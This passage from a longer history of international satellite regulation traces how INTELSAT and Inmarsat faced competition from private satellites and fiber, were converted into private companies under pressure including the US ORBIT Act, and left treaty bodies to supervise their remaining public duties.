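INTELSAT's members made the first exceptions for their own regional systems. In 1979 INTELSAT approved Eutelsat, a Western European system, and soon afterward Palapa in Southeast Asia and Arabsat in the Middle East. Eutelsat and Arabsat were consortia of countries, many of which also belonged to INTELSAT, so refusing them would have meant refusing its own members. None of the three systems threatened the busy transatlantic routes.

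In 1983 several American companies asked the FCC for permission to compete directly with INTELSAT. The 1962 Communications Satellite Act allowed additional systems if the national interest required them, and on 28 November 1984 President Reagan determined that it did. His administration required the companies to consult INTELSAT under the treaty and to sell capacity only for "communications not interconnected with public switched message networks", as quoted in the FCC's order. They could carry television and private business networks but not ordinary telephone calls, which were INTELSAT's main source of revenue.

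On 31 January 1985 INTELSAT adopted a resolution urging members not to take part in separate systems between the United States and Europe. According to Katkin, all 109 members except the United States supported it. A transatlantic satellite needs a ground station at the European end, so the resolution could have worked if European governments had followed it. But the members did not use the Article XIV(d) procedure to block the systems. The FCC authorized the first of them later that year, and Congress endorsed the President's policy.

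INTELSAT then relaxed the economic test in stages. A State Department official told GAO that it did so in response to American pressure. It first allowed each separate system 100 telephone circuits connected to the public network, and later 8,000 per satellite. In November 1991 the Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that the Bush administration had ordered completely open competition by 1997. In 1992 INTELSAT decided that rivals could offer anything except basic telephone service without causing it significant economic harm. Around 1994 Inmarsat adopted a general presumption that no satellite system would harm it economically. Competitors pointed out that Inmarsat could still drop this presumption if they began to take its customers.

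The technical test remained, and one dispute suggested that INTELSAT could use it for commercial purposes. Columbia Communications was leasing capacity on a NASA satellite over the Atlantic, close to a position where INTELSAT planned to operate its own satellite once the lease ended. When the NASA satellite remained usable longer than expected, Columbia asked to keep using it there, but INTELSAT found that this would cause unacceptable interference. The FCC concluded that INTELSAT had considered the position "too valuable from a commercial standpoint" and in May 1996 gave Columbia temporary permission to continue. COMSAT denied that INTELSAT had considered the position's commercial value.

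The limits on telephone traffic shielded INTELSAT's largest business, but they also had the unwanted effect of encouraging separate systems to specialize in television and business networks, which they could sell freely. Frieden notes that these became the most profitable parts of the market.

### PanAmSat and the Alpha Lyracom case

In 1988 Pan American Satellite (PanAmSat) launched the first private American satellite to offer international services. A year later its owner, Reynold Anselmo, and his company Alpha Lyracom sued COMSAT under antitrust law. According to Katkin, they accused COMSAT and INTELSAT of boycotting rival systems, delaying consultations required by the treaty, setting prices without regard to cost, and buying more satellite capacity than they needed.

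The district court in New York dismissed Alpha Lyracom's complaint against COMSAT in September 1990. INTELSAT's headquarters agreement with the United States gave immunity to representatives of member states, and the court held that this covered Signatories such as COMSAT. The Second Circuit agreed in *Alpha Lyracom Space Communications, Inc. v. Communications Satellite Corp.* (1991). It reasoned that Congress had created COMSAT to share in a monopoly and "did not expect that corporation to face antitrust liability" for decisions it made within INTELSAT about allowing competition.

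COMSAT was also a common carrier, a regulated company that sold service to the public, and it had no immunity in that role. The appeals court therefore sent the case back so that PanAmSat could bring claims about COMSAT's conduct as a carrier. In September 1996 the district court dismissed those claims too. It held that PanAmSat had not presented enough evidence of antitrust violations or of predatory pricing (selling below cost to drive out a competitor).

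PanAmSat made a last, narrower appeal over what the court called INTELSAT's "boycott resolution". In *Alpha Lyracom Space Communications, Inc. v. Comsat Corporation* (1997), the Second Circuit confirmed that PanAmSat could not base its claims on the resolution and ruled that the company could not require INTELSAT or COMSAT to hand over evidence about it.

Immunity damaged PanAmSat's case by excluding COMSAT's conduct within INTELSAT and by limiting the evidence PanAmSat could collect. The 1996 ruling does not show that INTELSAT's members treated PanAmSat fairly. GAO pointed out that the court did not find that the alleged conspiracy would have been against the participants' economic interests.

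### Optical fiber

Article XIV(d) protected INTELSAT only from other satellites, so INTELSAT had no treaty right to examine whether the first transatlantic fiber-optic cable, which AT&T completed in 1988, would cause it economic harm. An FCC guideline had offered some protection since 1971 by requiring AT&T to use cables and satellites to a reasonably equal extent on its transatlantic routes. The FCC ended this policy in 1988, partly because INTELSAT no longer needed guaranteed business.

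Fiber suited busy telephone routes especially well because one cable could carry a lot of traffic without the delay callers heard on geostationary satellite links. It was less useful for sending one television signal to many places. GAO's figures and Katkin's summary of FCC findings show how much the market had changed by the end of the century.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Countries with international fiber cables | 37 (1988) | Nearly 100 (1996) |
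| COMSAT's share of US international telephone traffic | About 34% (1987–88) | About 25% (1996) |
| INTELSAT's share of transoceanic video to and from the US | 80% (1993) | Just under 50% (1996) |
| Fiber traffic compared with satellite traffic on US routes overseas | – | 3 times for telephone calls, 6 times for private lines (1996) |
| INTELSAT's part of the world's commercial geostationary satellites | – | 17 of more than 200 (1999) |

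The count of countries comes from a study that consultants prepared for COMSAT in 1994, so the 1996 figure was presumably a projection. COMSAT also supplied the telephone shares, but the FCC's comparison supports the later one. If fiber carried three times as many calls as satellites, satellites carried a quarter of the total, and the restrictions on separate systems left most of that quarter to INTELSAT.

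The satellite count understates INTELSAT's size, because its satellites were unusually large. In 1996 it had about 1,300 standard transponders while PanAmSat had fewer than 200, and GAO estimated that INTELSAT had a quarter to a third of the world's satellite capacity. INTELSAT had also transferred several satellites to a spin-off in 1998.

The protections worked especially poorly against fiber because many of INTELSAT's owners also owned the cables. A telephone company could move its calls from INTELSAT to its own cable without asking a regulator to admit a foreign competitor. This reduced INTELSAT's business but did not necessarily make calls cheaper, because where one company controlled both the cable and access to INTELSAT, customers still had only one seller.

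### Did INTELSAT still have market power?

In 1990, Hahn and Kroszner compared INTELSAT's position in international satellite communications to AT&T's former near-monopoly of the American telephone system. By the mid-1990s, the US Justice Department and COMSAT disagreed about how much of that market power INTELSAT still had.

The Justice Department found in a confidential December 1995 draft, which GAO summarized, that INTELSAT did not dominate telephone service between the United States and countries with good fiber or private satellite links. But the department found that INTELSAT still had market power, the ability to keep prices above a competitive level, in telephone and private-line service to countries without such links, and in television and audio broadcasting. It attributed INTELSAT's dominance to its large share of transoceanic satellite capacity and to its Signatories' ability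 to keep rivals out of their home markets.

COMSAT answered that fiber, private satellites, and regional and domestic systems had together ended any substantial dominance. INTELSAT's Director General told Congress in 1998 that the organization faced "intense competition". The Justice Department had not counted regional and domestic systems as competitors because they did not serve the American market. That approach was reasonable for a broadcast from Africa to New York, but it omitted many of the options for a broadcaster trying to reach viewers within Asia or Europe.

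COMSAT's case is strongest for telephone calls on busy routes. In August 1996 the FCC found "substantial competition" in international telephone service, and in 1998 it concluded that cables competed effectively with INTELSAT on every major route to or from the United States. PanAmSat complained that long-term contracts still tied telephone companies to COMSAT. COMSAT replied that PanAmSat could have bid when those contracts came up for renegotiation in 1993 and 1994. This reply is not very convincing, because separate systems still faced limits on telephone traffic then. But the main reason COMSAT couldn't raise its prices was competition from cables, not from PanAmSat.

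The evidence on television is less clear. Broadcasters told GAO that they had a choice of satellites within most regions, although governments or telephone companies owned many of them. Several said that prices in Europe, where such ownership was common, were far higher than in most other areas. Broadcasters were more likely to use INTELSAT across oceans, where few other systems had capacity and INTELSAT had a network of ground stations in more than 136 countries. They also tended to choose it at short notice, because long contracts tied up much of its rivals' capacity. COMSAT explained that INTELSAT's public responsibilities required it to hold considerable spare capacity, which was expensive but gave it an advantage with news organizations that could not plan ahead.

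INTELSAT's video share fell from 80 percent to just under 50 in three years, which shows that customers were switching quickly. The figures come from COMSAT's consultants, who measured only the capacity in use. GAO thought this measure understated INTELSAT's position because its spare capacity let it take on new business more easily than its rivals could. INTELSAT therefore probably kept some market power in transoceanic television, but much less than in 1990.

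The Justice Department's finding is most convincing for telephone service to countries without fiber, many of them poor. INTELSAT's uniform charge limited how far it could exploit its position there, because raising the price of a type of circuit in those countries meant also raising it on routes where customers could switch to cable. Competition on busy routes therefore restrained wholesale prices on thin routes too, though not the markup that a local Signatory added.

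## How both organizations became private companies

Inmarsat transferred its satellites and business to a company in April 1999, and INTELSAT did the same in July 2001. Competitors and the US Congress had pressed for the change. Many of the owners wanted it too, partly because a treaty organization could not easily raise money for risky projects and partly because ordinary shares might be worth more than investment shares.

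### Pressure from competitors and Congress

Private satellite operators wanted the organizations broken up as well as stripped of their tax exemptions and legal immunity. According to Frieden, PanAmSat's founder Reynold Anselmo asked Congress to split them into several companies, each with at most two satellites over any ocean region. INTELSAT's large fleet was one of its main advantages over PanAmSat, so Anselmo stood to gain from a breakup even if customers did not.

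In June 1997 Representative Thomas Bliley introduced a bill that would have required INTELSAT to sell its satellites to companies owned by private shareholders. He predicted the sale would bring lower prices, better service and more choice. INTELSAT opposed the bill, and many of its competitors supported it. The House of Representatives passed it in 1998 by 403 to 16, but the Senate did not take it up. Bliley tried again in 1999, and Congress eventually passed the Senate's version, the Open-Market Reorganization for the Betterment of International Telecommunications Act, or ORBIT Act. The President signed it on 17 March 2000, according to the US Department of Commerce.

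By then Inmarsat was already a company and INTELSAT's members had resolved to follow.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October–November 1989 | Inmarsat's Director General calls for structural change |
| February–March 1996 | Inmarsat's Assembly decides that change is urgent |
| June 1997 | Bliley introduces his bill |
| March 1998 | INTELSAT's members approve the spin-off New Skies |
| April 1998 | Inmarsat's Assembly approves conversion into a company |
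| 1998 | The House passes Bliley's bill |
| April 1999 | Inmarsat becomes a company |
| 1999 | INTELSAT's Assembly resolves to become a company |
| January 2000 | INTELSAT's future operating company applies for US licenses |
| March 2000 | The ORBIT Act becomes law |
| November 2000 | INTELSAT's Assembly approves the terms of its conversion |
| July 2001 | INTELSAT transfers its satellites |

The ORBIT Act therefore could not have caused either decision, though it influenced the terms of INTELSAT's decision. In 1999 the State Department told Congress that the talks within INTELSAT were going well and that no law was necessary. Representative John Dingell warned that the United States could not "by legislative fiat" impose its will on 143 other countries.

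The earlier House vote may still have hastened INTELSAT's decision. INTELSAT's members knew that Congress might act, and Katkin reports that the United States played a leading role in winning support for the 1999 resolution. Congress had less influence on Inmarsat's decision, because Inmarsat's Assembly had called for urgent change more than a year before Bliley introduced his bill.

### Why the owners wanted a company

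INTELSAT's Director General, Conny Kullman, told the Senate in 1998 that his organization was "somewhat handicapped". It had to serve every part of the world, seek consensus among 143 members, and sell only satellite capacity, while its competitors could offer customers a complete service. Shortly after the 1999 resolution, the Board of Governors gave seven reasons why INTELSAT could not remain an intergovernmental organization in the medium term:

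1. Its cumbersome structure kept prices from responding to the market.
2. Unlimited liability made its owners too cautious.
3. It made decisions slowly, and competitors could observe the process.
4. It had only restricted access to share markets.
5. A member's investment depended on its use of the satellites.
6. It had difficulty making money from its intellectual property.
7. Governments determined who could distribute its services.

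Unlimited liability and the lack of outside shareholders made large projects especially difficult, because every Signatory had to share the cost and the risk. A company could instead sell new shares to investors who wanted to take part.

The Board did not mention that INTELSAT's owners might profit from privatization. Under the operating agreement, a Signatory could sell its share only at the accounting value. Frieden noted in 1996 that the prospect of privatization had already raised COMSAT's share price considerably. By 2000, according to Katkin, 63 private Signatories, which had shareholders of their own, owned about 70 percent of INTELSAT, and 80 government-owned Signatories held the rest.

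Inmarsat's owners had similar motives. In *The Privatization of Inmarsat*, Sagar (1998) writes that the value of their investment was a vital concern for many Signatories, especially large ones. Sagar was Inmarsat's senior attorney and knew the negotiations well, but he regarded the result as a success. He also cites demands from members and regulators that Inmarsat give up its tax and legal privileges, which had been one of the main advantages of staying a treaty organization.

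### ICO, the handheld telephone company

Inmarsat's members moved one risky project into a separate company before they agreed to convert Inmarsat itself. In the early 1990s several private groups, including Iridium and Globalstar, planned satellite networks for handheld telephones. Inmarsat feared for its business and began to develop its own, called Inmarsat-P. Frieden puts the cost at about $2.6 billion for ten satellites in orbits well below geostationary height. Inmarsat would normally have called on every Signatory for its share of the capital, about $600 million in COMSAT's case.

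Some Signatories refused. Sagar explains that several considered the project too risky without limited liability. Others mainly served ships and had little interest in telephones for people on land. Some members also objected to Inmarsat using its privileges, or revenue from its existing services, to compete with private companies. Some doubted that the Council could run the project decisively enough.

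The Council therefore decided to create a private company, later named ICO Global Communications. Inmarsat's convention did not expressly allow it to transfer part of its business to a new company, but in December 1994 the Assembly ruled that the plan was consistent with the convention. ICO raised more than $1.5 billion, mostly from Inmarsat's Signatories, and Inmarsat kept a minority stake. Inmarsat also had two seats on ICO's board, according to Lyall (1996) in *Privatisation and International Telecommunications Organisations*. Francis Lyall, a law professor at Aberdeen, was one of the most persistent critics of privatization.

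Competitors feared that Inmarsat, its Signatories and their governments would favor ICO. To reduce that risk, Inmarsat and ICO had to deal with each other as independent businesses. When members later discussed converting Inmarsat itself into a private company, some worried that the two might merge and dominate the handheld market or take most of the radio frequencies available for it.

Sagar reports a nearly opposite complaint, that Inmarsat had given away a valuable business. Neither worry proved justified. ICO filed for bankruptcy protection in August 1999, before it had begun commercial service and in the same month as Iridium. If Inmarsat had built the network itself, all its members would have shared the loss, including those that wanted only a service for ships. The refusal to invest protected Inmarsat from a very expensive mistake, although it had looked like a weakness of the cooperative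 in 1994.

Even with ICO, Inmarsat still had difficulty financing other new services. In early 1996 the Council rejected a plan for a worldwide navigation service because many Signatories would not put more capital into Inmarsat as it was then organized.

### New Skies

INTELSAT created its own separate company, New Skies Satellites, in 1998. A working party proposed it in February, the Meeting of Signatories approved it on 27 March, and the Assembly of Parties did so four days later. According to Lyall (1998), in *Developments in International Telecommunications*, the company would be based in the Netherlands and sell television and multimedia services. INTELSAT would transfer five satellites to it at their accounting value, along with a sixth meant for television.

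INTELSAT kept 10 percent of New Skies in a trust without voting rights. The other 90 percent went directly to the Signatories in proportion to their INTELSAT shares. No officer or governor of INTELSAT could sit on the New Skies board, and no investor could own more than 17 percent of the company. New Skies had no tax or legal privileges and planned to offer shares to the public after about a year.

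American policy partly explains this separation. In February 1997 the US Trade Representative warned that an INTELSAT affiliate would not get access to the American market unless it was independent. Competitors had reason to worry about a company with the same owners as INTELSAT, since many of those owners also controlled access to their home markets. A public offering could dilute that common ownership, which the ban on shared directors left in place.

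Lyall feared that several companies in one media group might each buy a stake below the 17 percent limit and then act together. He also noticed that INTELSAT's members had promised to treat all satellite companies fairly only where this was "consistent with national law", which left governments room to favor some companies.

Frieden had warned in 1996 that a commercial offshoot might take the newest satellites and leave the basic telephone service with old ones. INTELSAT kept 17 satellites, so it remained much larger than its spin-off, New Skies, but the count alone does not show how well the assets were divided. New Skies sold shares to the public in October 2000. The spin-off did not satisfy those who wanted to privatize INTELSAT itself, and INTELSAT's Assembly resolved to do so the year after approving the spin-off.

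### Inmarsat's long route to a company

Inmarsat's first Director General, Olof Lundberg, called for a more commercial structure in 1989. Two years later the Assembly set up a working group, which spent much of 1991–93 looking for ways to improve the existing organization. Together with the Council, it studied pricing, outside capital, joint ventures, the protection of business secrets and faster ways to amend the treaty. The dispute over ICO then took up most of the next year.

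From 1995 members compared four models:

- a treaty organization for existing services, with separate companies for new ones;
- the existing organization with new rules on finance and management;
- a corporation created by treaty but organized much like a company;
- an ordinary company under national law, supervised by a small treaty organization.

The proposal for separate companies had little support because it seemed likely to produce another ICO. Revising Inmarsat's rules did not go far enough for some of the most important members. A treaty corporation could have met many of the demands on finance and management, but legal experts doubted that courts everywhere would respect its owners' limited liability. The Signatories would not take the risk that a court in a country outside the treaty might hold them responsible for the corporation's debts. The prospects for selling its shares on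 a stock exchange were also poor.

The members disagreed mainly along lines of wealth and national policy. Developed countries that had invested heavily in Inmarsat and privatized their own telephone companies wanted it to become a private company. A more varied group, including many developing countries, accepted some reform but wanted Inmarsat to remain an intergovernmental organization. They feared that a company might stop serving unprofitable areas and that they would have little influence over it as small shareholders.

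In early 1996 Inmarsat's Assembly decided that any new structure had to preserve the maritime distress service and some form of intergovernmental control. In February 1997 the United Kingdom formally proposed a company under national law. Later that year the Council deadlocked for six months, partly over whether to require the company to list its shares on a stock exchange. The Council recommended the plan in March 1998, and the Assembly approved it the next month.

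Members could not wait for the usual ratification of the amendments, which would probably have taken years. International law allows states to apply a treaty provisionally before it enters into force, but they rarely do this by a decision of an organization's assembly. Some countries' constitutions also forbade provisional application without a new law. Inmarsat's lawyers therefore suggested making the decision subject to each country's law, so that these countries would not have to oppose it and their Signatories could still exchange their shares. In September 1998 the Assembly agreed, without a vote, to apply the amendments from 1 April 1999.

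### From investment shares to company stock

Inmarsat's Signatories exchanged their investment shares for ordinary shares in a British holding company, without any cash payment. A Signatory with 10 percent of Inmarsat received 10 percent of the company.

The company limited each investor to 15 percent of the shares but let COMSAT keep its stake of about 22 percent for the time being. Lyall specifies that COMSAT's votes would still be capped at 15 percent. For the first year, shareholders could trade only among themselves. After that the company could bring in new investors, and it planned a public offering within about two years. The board would have up to 15 directors, three of whom would represent small shareholders or developing countries.

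The exchange ended the link between ownership and use. In the earlier example, A used more of the system than it owned and C used less, until a reset matched their shares to their use. After conversion there are no resets, so A keeps paying for the use of C's capital unless it buys more shares at a price their owners will accept.

The price of satellite capacity also starts to matter. Suppose the company raises total charges from $400 million to $500 million while use stays the same, and it still distributes everything left after $150 million in operating costs.

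| Member | Use | Shares | Net cost at $400m in charges | Net cost at $500m in charges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 50% | $115m | $125m |
| B | 30% | 30% | $45m | $45m |
| C | 10% | 20% | −$10m | −$20m |

The increase moves $10 million a year from A to C. Under the old rules, the next reset would have ended this transfer. Now it continues, so heavy users have a lasting interest in low prices and large shareholders have a lasting interest in high ones.

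The Signatories that ran Inmarsat's ground stations anticipated this problem. As Council members, they had helped set the wholesale prices they paid, and they refused to support the conversion without an agreement to protect their business. For five years the company had to provide existing services to them at steadily falling cost, and it could not run ground stations or resell services in competition with them. Sagar thought the agreement might limit the company's opportunities, though the company remained free to introduce new services. Customers got no comparable protection from the ground stations' markups.

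### What the ORBIT Act required of INTELSAT

INTELSAT's future operating company, Intelsat LLC, applied to the FCC in January 2000 for licenses covering 17 existing and ten planned satellites. The Signatories owned this Delaware company. Congress passed the ORBIT Act two months later and made access to the American market depend on several conditions:

- INTELSAT's successor had to be an ordinary company with shareholders, organized under the law of one country.
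- It had to give up all tax and legal privileges, as well as preferential access to orbital positions.
- The remaining treaty organization could own no part of it.
- A public share offering had to reduce the former Signatories' ownership substantially.
- INTELSAT had to stop using Article XIV(d) to review competitors' satellites.

The last condition had become less important because, as Lyall notes, INTELSAT decided in March 1997 that no competitor could cause it significant economic harm. But the technical review still gave INTELSAT some influence, and the Act moved that review to the International Telecommunication Union.

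Until INTELSAT met the conditions, the Act barred it from adding certain services in the United States, such as television broadcast directly to homes. If it missed the deadlines, it could also lose most of its existing American business except basic telephone service and occasional television. As a reward for privatizing, Intelsat could sell communications services within the United States, which the FCC had not allowed INTELSAT to do.

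The European Commission objected to the ORBIT Act in August 2000. GAO's *Intelsat Privatization and the Implementation of the ORBIT Act* (2004) reports the Commission's concern that the Act might conflict with US obligations under the World Trade Organization (WTO). The Commission said it would consider a formal complaint if the United States used the Act against European interests. INTELSAT complied with the Act, so the United States did not have to impose the penalties, and no dispute followed.

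The FCC approved the license applications in August 2000, effective upon the transfer. INTELSAT's Board then recommended the United States as the licensing country but kept the United Kingdom as a fallback in case the American terms got worse. In November all 144 member governments approved the privatization plan, according to SpaceDaily's *Intelsat Privatization Plan Formally Approved* (2000).

On 18 July 2001 INTELSAT transferred its satellites and nearly all its other assets and debts to Intelsat Ltd., a Bermuda holding company, and its subsidiaries. Intelsat LLC held the US licenses and worked from INTELSAT's old headquarters in Washington. Each owner received stock in proportion to its investment, so COMSAT's 21.8 percent share of INTELSAT became an equal share of the new company.

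INTELSAT, like Inmarsat, went ahead with the transfer before its members had ratified the treaty changes. The amendments needed acceptance by 96 countries holding two-thirds of the investment shares. The ninety-sixth country ratified on 1 September 2004, and the changes took effect on 30 November, more than three years after the transfer. The original treaty allowed only 18 months for amendments to take effect, so members must have extended or set aside that limit.

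### The share offering that became a sale

The transfer turned INTELSAT into a company but hardly changed who owned it. GAO calculated that former Signatories held 86.1 percent of Intelsat in July 2001 and still held 76.6 percent in May 2004. The later figure includes COMSAT, which the defense company Lockheed Martin had bought in 2000. Some of those GAO consulted argued that COMSAT should no longer count as a former Signatory, because Lockheed had never been one. Without COMSAT, the 2004 share was 54.8 percent.

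Congress wanted a public offering to bring in new owners. Some competitors thought the privatization was incomplete without one, because telephone companies that owned Intelsat shares might still prefer Intelsat when they bought satellite capacity. The deadline for the offering was repeatedly extended.

| Decision | Deadline for the offering |
|---|---|
| ORBIT Act, March 2000 | October 2001 |
| Extension by the FCC | 31 December 2002 |
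| Amendment by Congress, October 2002 | 31 December 2003 |
| Extension by the FCC, December 2003 | 30 June 2004 |
| Amendment by Congress, May 2004 | 30 June 2005, or 31 December 2005 with FCC approval |

The FCC granted its extensions because of poor market conditions. Intelsat registered for an offering in March 2004 but withdrew the registration in late May, after Congress gave it more time. On 16 August it announced that its board had agreed to sell the company to four private investors. Shareholders approved the sale in October by a majority of 99 percent.

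The ORBIT Act still required Intelsat to offer shares to the public, so Congress amended it again on 25 October 2004 to allow a private sale instead, if it sufficiently reduced the former Signatories' ownership. The small group of private buyers completed the purchase on 28 January 2005, and the FCC ruled in April that Intelsat had met the Act's final condition.

Intelsat's buyers paid $3 billion in cash and took on $2 billion of its debt, so the sellers received less than the $5 billion usually given as the price. Intelsat had apparently incurred much of that debt only days earlier. COMSAT's 21.8 percent share would have brought in roughly $650 million. The cash payment was about equal to the estimated $3 billion value of the assets INTELSAT transferred in 2001, which suggests that shareholders made little capital gain between the transfer and the sale. The comparison is inexact because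 Intelsat had since bought more satellites and borrowed money.

Inmarsat did not hold its planned share offering on time either. In February 2004 the company told the FCC that new investors had bought a majority of its shares and that it had issued bonds to the public. It argued that these steps satisfied the ORBIT Act. The FCC had not yet decided when GAO reported in September.

### Could the cooperatives have changed without a sale?

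Frieden argued in 1996 that INTELSAT and Inmarsat could become more commercial without privatization. Their rules already allowed them to cut staff, simplify procedures and lower some prices to meet competition, and INTELSAT was adding satellites and winning customers in new markets. He accepted that a well-designed privatization could benefit consumers. But he thought the U.S. government favored change mainly because both the organizations and their competitors wanted it, for different reasons.

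Frieden proposed dividing each organization's work between a cooperative and a separate company. The cooperative would keep its privileges and provide basic services at averaged prices, while the company would sell newer and riskier services without privileges. The cooperative would need a fair share of modern satellites and all the retained earnings. Frieden doubted that private operators would replace its telephone service. PanAmSat, for example, earned about 83 percent of its 1996 revenue from broadcasting and very little from telephone calls.

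The Board's complaint about slow pricing is a weak argument against Frieden. INTELSAT had offered discounts when a rival threatened its business, as in the Caribbean in the 1980s. The main legal obstacle to pricing each route separately was the treaty's uniform rate, which protected users on routes with little traffic. Privatization could make prices more flexible only by weakening that protection or replacing it with another.

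Members could also loosen the link between investment and use. The New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs & Trade's *Amendment to Article 6 and 22 of the Operating Agreement* records that members agreed in April 1995 to change how investment shares were allocated, and that the change took effect in September 1996. By July 2001, investors that had never been Signatories owned 13.9 percent of INTELSAT. Distribution was harder to reform. A 1996 amendment would have let each country name several Signatories, but the ministry's *Amendment (to implement multiple signatory arrangements) of the Operating Agreement* lists it as not in force. Many countries did let users buy directly from INTELSAT, which required no change to the treaty.

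Frieden's plan would have protected investors in the new company, but it did not solve the cooperative's own problems with liability and capital. The cooperative's members would still have faced unlimited claims and had to pay for replacement satellites. Inmarsat's lawyers had found that even a new treaty might not limit the owners' liability in every country. The risk was probably small for an established telephone service, but it was a serious obstacle to a project as large as ICO.

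Inmarsat's experience also suggests that Frieden underestimated how difficult it would be to get members to agree to reform. Its members looked for internal reforms for more than two years and later rejected two models that would have kept the business within a treaty organization. This does not prove that reform was impossible, since members that hoped to sell their shares had little reason to make a reformed cooperative work.

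### Were the organizations inefficient?

Lyall objected to the purpose of privatization as well as the method. He regarded INTELSAT as an international public utility and cited the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, under which countries must explore and use space for the benefit of all. He thought INTELSAT met that duty by charging uniform rates and serving the whole world, even if this made it slower or more expensive on some routes. He conceded in 1996 that complaints about its efficiency might be partly justified, but he did not think they were a good reason for private ownership. Katkin quotes a 2000 article in which Lyall mocked the claim that a company would be "leaner, fitter" and called the level playing field "mythical".

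The competition figures give Lyall some support. INTELSAT's share of international traffic fell, but its revenue grew by roughly 30 percent after inflation between 1987 and 1999, so the loss of share does not necessarily mean it was inefficient. The Board's seven reasons concerned how quickly INTELSAT could change its prices, raise money and enter new businesses, not the cost of running satellites.

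Those were still real disadvantages. PanAmSat's revenue more than doubled in 1996, so companies that could expand quickly in television had much to gain. INTELSAT also owed some of its revenue to legal protection and long relationships with telephone companies. Neither Lyall nor the Board compared INTELSAT's cost per unit of capacity with a private operator's, which would be a fair test of its efficiency.

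Privatization let Intelsat enter a market that had been closed to INTELSAT, the intergovernmental organization. In March 2004 the company bought four satellites over North America and began to carry television within the United States. An American rule had kept INTELSAT out of that market, but Congress could have removed the rule without requiring a sale.

Competitors also gained better access to foreign markets after 2000. Most of the companies and experts GAO interviewed credited WTO agreements and the privatization of national telephone companies, though one company thought the ORBIT Act had also helped by weakening the ownership link between those telephone companies and Intelsat. The Act seems to have reinforced a change already under way.

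Lyall also had an objection unrelated to efficiency. A company needs a home country, and that country's courts and government can give it orders. In 1996 he worried that a government might force a privatized INTELSAT to cut off a country with which that government had a dispute. Writing after both conversions, Lyall (2004) still had doubts and questioned how robust the arrangements for protecting the public interest were.

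## The public duties that remained after privatization

When the member states gave up their satellites, they kept a small treaty body for each system. The International Mobile Satellite Organization (IMSO) supervises satellite distress services for ships. The International Telecommunications Satellite Organization (ITSO) supervises the duties that Intelsat accepted in 2001. Neither body owns satellites, so each relies on a public services agreement, a contract in which a company promises to perform public duties and help pay for their supervision.

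IMSO and the company Inmarsat agreed on a new contract in 2025, while ITSO and Intelsat had been in dispute over money since 2019.

### Distress services at sea

Ships use the Global Maritime Distress and Safety System to send distress alerts, take part in rescues, and receive weather and navigation warnings. The International Maritime Organization, the United Nations' maritime agency, decides which satellite services can be part of the system.

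On 9 September 2025, IMSO and two Inmarsat companies ended their 1999 agreement and signed a replacement. IMSO's *Public Services Agreement* (2025) covers the long-established Inmarsat C service and Fleet Safety, which the IMO recognized in 2018. Inmarsat must provide both to ships at all times. It must give three years' notice before changing or dropping a recognized service and five years' notice before ending them all. IMSO must also confirm any such step, and the IMO must endorse it.

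The company must also follow the IMO's policy on charges for distress and safety messages. It has to rehearse, with IMSO present, its recovery from a satellite failure, and report any unexpected interruption within 24 hours.

The agreement imposes no other public duties. It does not require cheap ordinary calls or service to remote areas on land, although developing countries had earlier worried about unprofitable areas.

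Until the 2025 agreement ends, the two Inmarsat companies need IMSO's written consent to change certain articles of association, the rules by which a company governs itself. This right is similar to the special share that governments sometimes keep when they privatize a company, which lets them veto certain changes. The agreement mentions no such share.

IMSO has no veto over new owners. The companies generally need its approval to transfer their duties, but the agreement makes an exception for mergers and acquisitions. The company Inmarsat now belongs to Viasat, an American satellite operator that did not sign the agreement. Inmarsat New Ventures, a holding company within the group, promised to make sure that the operating company performs its duties.

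If IMSO believes the company is breaking its obligations and informal talks fail, it can take the following steps:

1. It sends a confidential warning letter with a deadline, and can call a meeting with senior executives within ten working days.
2. If the problem continues, it sends a letter of non-compliance and gives a copy to the head of the IMO.
3. If the company misses the new deadline, IMSO recommends that the IMO keep its recognition of the service on certain conditions, suspend it or withdraw it.
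4. The IMO makes a decision that binds both sides. If it withdraws recognition, the agreement ends.

Losing recognition would probably be expensive for Inmarsat, because shipowners could no longer use its equipment to meet international distress rules. But shipowners would then have to buy other equipment, and a threat to withdraw recognition would hardly be credible if Inmarsat were the only provider. Patrick Masambu, then ITSO's Director General, notes in *Contribution from the Director General on ToRs 1, 3 and 5* (2025) that the IMO has also recognized the American company Iridium and, more recently, China's BeiDou. These alternatives make it easier to act against Inmarsat.

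The agreement is weaker on insolvency. If Inmarsat became insolvent, it would have to consult IMSO about finding another company to continue the service. If no company took over, IMSO could end the agreement but could not run the satellites, so ships would depend on the remaining providers.

### What Intelsat promised

Intelsat accepted three duties, which ITSO calls the Core Principles. It had to maintain worldwide coverage and connections, serve countries and users that depended on its satellites, and give everyone access without discrimination.

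Countries with no other international link received extra protection through lifeline connectivity obligation contracts. According to Katkin, these contracts guaranteed that Intelsat would maintain or expand its service, and the company could not charge developing countries more than they had paid before privatization. ITSO reviewed applications for this protection and helped customers in disputes with Intelsat.

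The contracts capped prices but, unlike INTELSAT's uniform charge, did not make them equal across routes. In the earlier example, users of the busy and thin routes all paid $1.50 a unit. With a ceiling at that price, Intelsat could cut the busy-route price to $1.20 to meet competition and still charge $1.50 on the thin route.

Whether Intelsat could afford this depended on its costs. At the full costs in that example, its $18 profit on the busy route would not cover the $45 loss on the thin one. But if most of the thin route's cost was fixed, a company with spare capacity could keep its promise fairly cheaply.

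### What ITSO can do if the company breaks its word

ITSO can take the company to arbitration under the public services agreement, but must pay its own legal costs unless the arbitrator awards them. Inmarsat, by contrast, must pay all the costs of an arbitration, including IMSO's reasonable legal fees.

Intelsat is also supposed to give ITSO enough information to judge whether the company is keeping the Core Principles. The agreement does not specify what information this includes. ITSO and Intelsat later settled the question, but Masambu says Intelsat stopped honoring the settlement. He wanted financial penalties for poor performance, but the agreement does not provide for them.

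ITSO's other protection comes from the orbital positions and frequencies that INTELSAT passed to the company. ITSO's members call them the Parties' Common Heritage. The United States and the United Kingdom register the positions and frequencies internationally and license their use. The FCC has attached conditions concerning ITSO to some of Intelsat's satellite licenses, but only the FCC can enforce them.

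ITSO (2025) describes a treaty amendment that took effect on 16 January 2017. It applies if the company gives up a frequency, uses it in a way the treaty does not allow, or declares bankruptcy. The two governments may then authorize only companies with a public services agreement to use that frequency.

This rule does more to preserve the duties when another operator takes over than to punish a company that neglects them. Intelsat already had an agreement when it went bankrupt, so the rule did not prevent it from keeping its frequencies. The International Telecommunication Union can also cancel the registrations of unused frequencies, which then lose their protection. Masambu therefore asked both governments to list unused and suspended frequencies in their reports to ITSO every six months.

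### Katkin's assessment in 2005

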